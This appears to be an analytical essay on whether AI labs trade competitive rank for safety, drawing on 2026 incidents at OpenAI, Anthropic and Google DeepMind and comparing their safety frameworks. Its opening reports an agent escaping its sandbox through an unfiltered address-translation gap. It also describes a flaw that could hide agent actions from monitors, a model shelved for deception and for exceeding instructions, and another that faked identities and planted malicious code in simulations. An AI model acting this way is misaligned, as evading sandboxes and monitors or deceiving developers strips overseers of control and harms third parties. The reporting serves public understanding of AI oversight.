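On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research agents got round the network restrictions again. Told to look for information, the agent tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found that its sandbox (the sealed environment in which it ran) did not properly filter the system that translates web addresses, and used this gap to contact a public chatbot. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached staff three minutes later. OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run and paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It kept ChatGPT and its developer services running.

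The company announced this second pause hours after admitting that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, adds that OpenAI expected to need to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of their own sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had done a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they also found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds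 of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, but they had not checked the patches.

### The model OpenAI did not release

While training was stopped, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too ready to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). She also said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and when released.

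This is very close to the bad month imagined near the start, and OpenAI held its model back. The race model would have predicted fewer precautions that autumn, because Google was catching up quickly and Anthropic was ahead.

Scrapping Astra 6.1 had downsides for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic and that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. He credited the company for the decision but thought a government should have been making it.

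But OpenAI already had a strong model on sale, GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old. It also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it lost only the last stages of work on GPT-6.1 and kept the base model, the most expensive part. And OpenAI evidently had lower standards for Astra. It did not withdraw the model after the UK's AI Security Institute reported, on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, that Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so its behaviour in the real world might be better, but it also attacked targets that it described as real.

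OpenAI has shown that it will give up a launch for the sake of safety, but not that it would give up a product customers already pay for, which would be a harder test.

### What caution cost in rank

At the end of September, GPT-6 Astra was level with Google's new Gemini 4 Argon on the Artificial Analysis index. By 28 October, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon had both passed it, and without a GPT-6.1, OpenAI was third at best. GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in mid-November. On this measure, caution lowered OpenAI's ranking by a place or so for about three weeks.

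It is unclear whether OpenAI would have ranked higher if it had never paused. Scores near the top of the index rose by about 23 points in the seven months to the end of September, or a little over three points a month. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so if they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, it would have lost slightly under three points. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored between Neon's 60 and Fable 5.2's 65, so it was at most five points behind the leader. Three more points might have put it first or left its rank unchanged. Artificial Analysis also made its index harder in October, which makes this estimate even rougher.

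The true loss could have been smaller than three points, because the pauses covered only part of the company's research and staff could prepare experiments to run later. It could also have been larger, because the biggest training run was on hold in August, and a delay to such a run would show up in a model released months later.

Rivals were slowing down as well. Anthropic had found three escapes of its own when it reviewed more than 141,000 security tests. It responded by moving about 150 product engineers into security and reliability work, and it paused training that it considered inessential, according to Qianlong. In November it delayed its next model. A lab loses less ground by slowing down if its main rival does the same, so OpenAI's experience is a poor guide to how much ground it would have lost if its rivals had continued at full speed.

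The episode also does not prove that OpenAI cares about safety independently of its competitive position. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Another accident like the one in July could have led to lawsuits or a government order to stop, so even a lab whose only goal was the frontier might have paused to protect its position. The shelved model is better evidence than the pauses because customers had not yet encountered its faults. However, OpenAI's recent record gave it more reason to fear releasing a deceptive product than a company with a clean record would have had.

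A single case is weak evidence. OpenAI is large, was already near the top, and paused for only weeks. A smaller lab that did the same might lose investors it could not replace. To learn how much caution usually sets a lab back, we would need a dozen such decisions by different labs, including some in which the cautious lab never recovered its place.

### Chips, people and testing time

Labs don't always keep their promises of resources for safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, called Superalignment, 20% of the compute it had secured by then, for use over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that it had never received the promised share.

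Even if OpenAI had kept its promise to give safety research a fifth of its 2023 compute, that amount would soon have been a small share of the total. By its own figures, OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023 and 1.9 in 2025, so the promised compute would have been only about 2% of the 2025 total. To protect safety research from the race, a lab has to promise a share of its future compute and keep that promise even when the amount becomes enormous.

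In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitored. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

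If a lab spends 60 of its 100 units of compute on monitored activity, the monitors need another 12, which the lab must buy or take from other work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI would not bill customers for this extra compute. This is a serious expense, and a lab that valued only this month's ranking would resent it.

Monitoring, however, catches a model that misbehaves in ways the monitors can recognise, while the Superalignment team's research was meant to find out how to make models behave well in the first place, even when they are far more capable than people. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest. It extended the system to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on its stronger models only after one of its agents had attacked another company. OpenAI moved chips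 to monitoring in response to an accident, as Google had moved chips to coding in response to a rival's success.

Anthropic publishes more about its safety plans than about its safety budget, and its archive of old goals includes those that missed their deadlines. One project was to build a small prototype of a research environment with extreme security, to see how much the security would slow people down. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first stage from April to May, and then to the end of September, because it wanted the same people for more urgent security work, a reason unrelated to its rank among AI labs. It later finished most of the project but left out the physical security controls, again in favour of other work.

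Another of Anthropic's goals was to attack its own arguments that Claude is safe, partly by checking whether its methods could catch models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. In October it reported that it had done this, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also tried checking a sample of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow, and stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. Stopping is a sensible way to save effort if the other reviews are good, but it would also seem sensible to a hurried lab whose other reviews were bad, and outsiders can't easily tell which kind of lab they are looking at.

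Safety researchers may be shorter of time than of chips. In its goals for 2026, Anthropic warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model, the study of its internal workings, might take longer than the release schedule allowed. It also wrote that it would usually let staff start using a new model before the model's alignment audit was finished, provided the audit followed within a reasonable time. By October, all its recent safety reports included evidence from interpretability, so release dates had not made Anthropic skip that work. But letting staff use models before their audits are finished matters more as labs rely more on their newest models for research.

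OpenAI made its safety review requirements stricter in 2026, after years of faster testing. Reports in 2025, cited by The Decoder, described safety reviews much shorter than the one for GPT-4. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI conceded that the stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

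### What the frameworks allow when a rival is careless

Most labs have written down conditions under which they will stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections against it are ready. In principle, this commitment limits how a lab can pursue the frontier, but it becomes harder to keep when a rival develops the same ability and doesn't stop.

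In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected at the time.

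The conditions are stricter than the critics' complaints might suggest, and the duty to announce a change is valuable because outsiders can hold OpenAI to it. But the last condition ties OpenAI's safety to that of the most careless lab. In the race model, too, the leader is always safer than the follower, by exactly the size of its lead, but both can still be very unsafe. If a rival halves its precautions, OpenAI could lower its own and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but a company can usually argue that one more risky model adds little risk to a world that already has one.

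OpenAI's leadership also has the final decision on safeguards. It can accept or reject what the company's safety advisory group recommends, with oversight from a committee of the board. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California and European Union requirements, says that some of the company's practices go beyond what the law demands, and those are presumably the ones it would find easiest to drop.

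In practice, OpenAI tightened its rules during the autumn, and there is no sign that it used the clause. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The paper described a full safety case, like those engineers make for aircraft, as something to aim for. For now, OpenAI pursues the frontier within limits, at some loss to itself, but its managers set those limits and could loosen them.

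Anthropic divides its promises more sharply. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, separates the protections Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do from those it merely recommends to the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promises at least its third level of protection for any of its models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The broader requirement for a strong argument that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely has become a recommendation that Anthropic will "strive to advance".

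A floor like this works like the fixed minimum in the example of the 100 units of compute. It holds when a rival launches, and everyone inside the company knows in advance that it will. But it covers only the listed weapons risks, so it doesn't apply to a model that deceives its developers, as GPT-6.1 did. For that kind of fault, an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the company's duty to delay depend on what its rivals have and how careful they are.

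For Anthropic, the frontier is a constrained objective where weapons are concerned. Elsewhere it is closer to an ordinary top priority, in which safety weighs heavily but has no guaranteed minimum. Anthropic has been more cautious than its written policy requires, delaying one model in November and keeping another for internal use. That reflects well on its leaders, but a new chief executive could abandon this caution without breaking a promise.

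The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was the loosest of the three on this point. It recommended some protections for the industry as a whole, on the grounds that they would do society little good unless every lab adopted them, and it warned that DeepMind's own adoption might depend on what other labs did. OpenAI's clause takes effect only after OpenAI has confirmed that a rival released something dangerous. DeepMind's required only that other labs had not adopted similar rules, and at any given time some lab probably hasn't.

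Google's conduct is also less informative. It delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro for a long time because of weak results in areas such as coding. This shows that Google will hold back a model that isn't good enough, but it doesn't show what Google would do with one that was good enough to lead and failed its alignment tests. Of the three labs, Google has given outsiders the least reason to believe that it would keep to its limits if doing so meant losing its place at the frontier.
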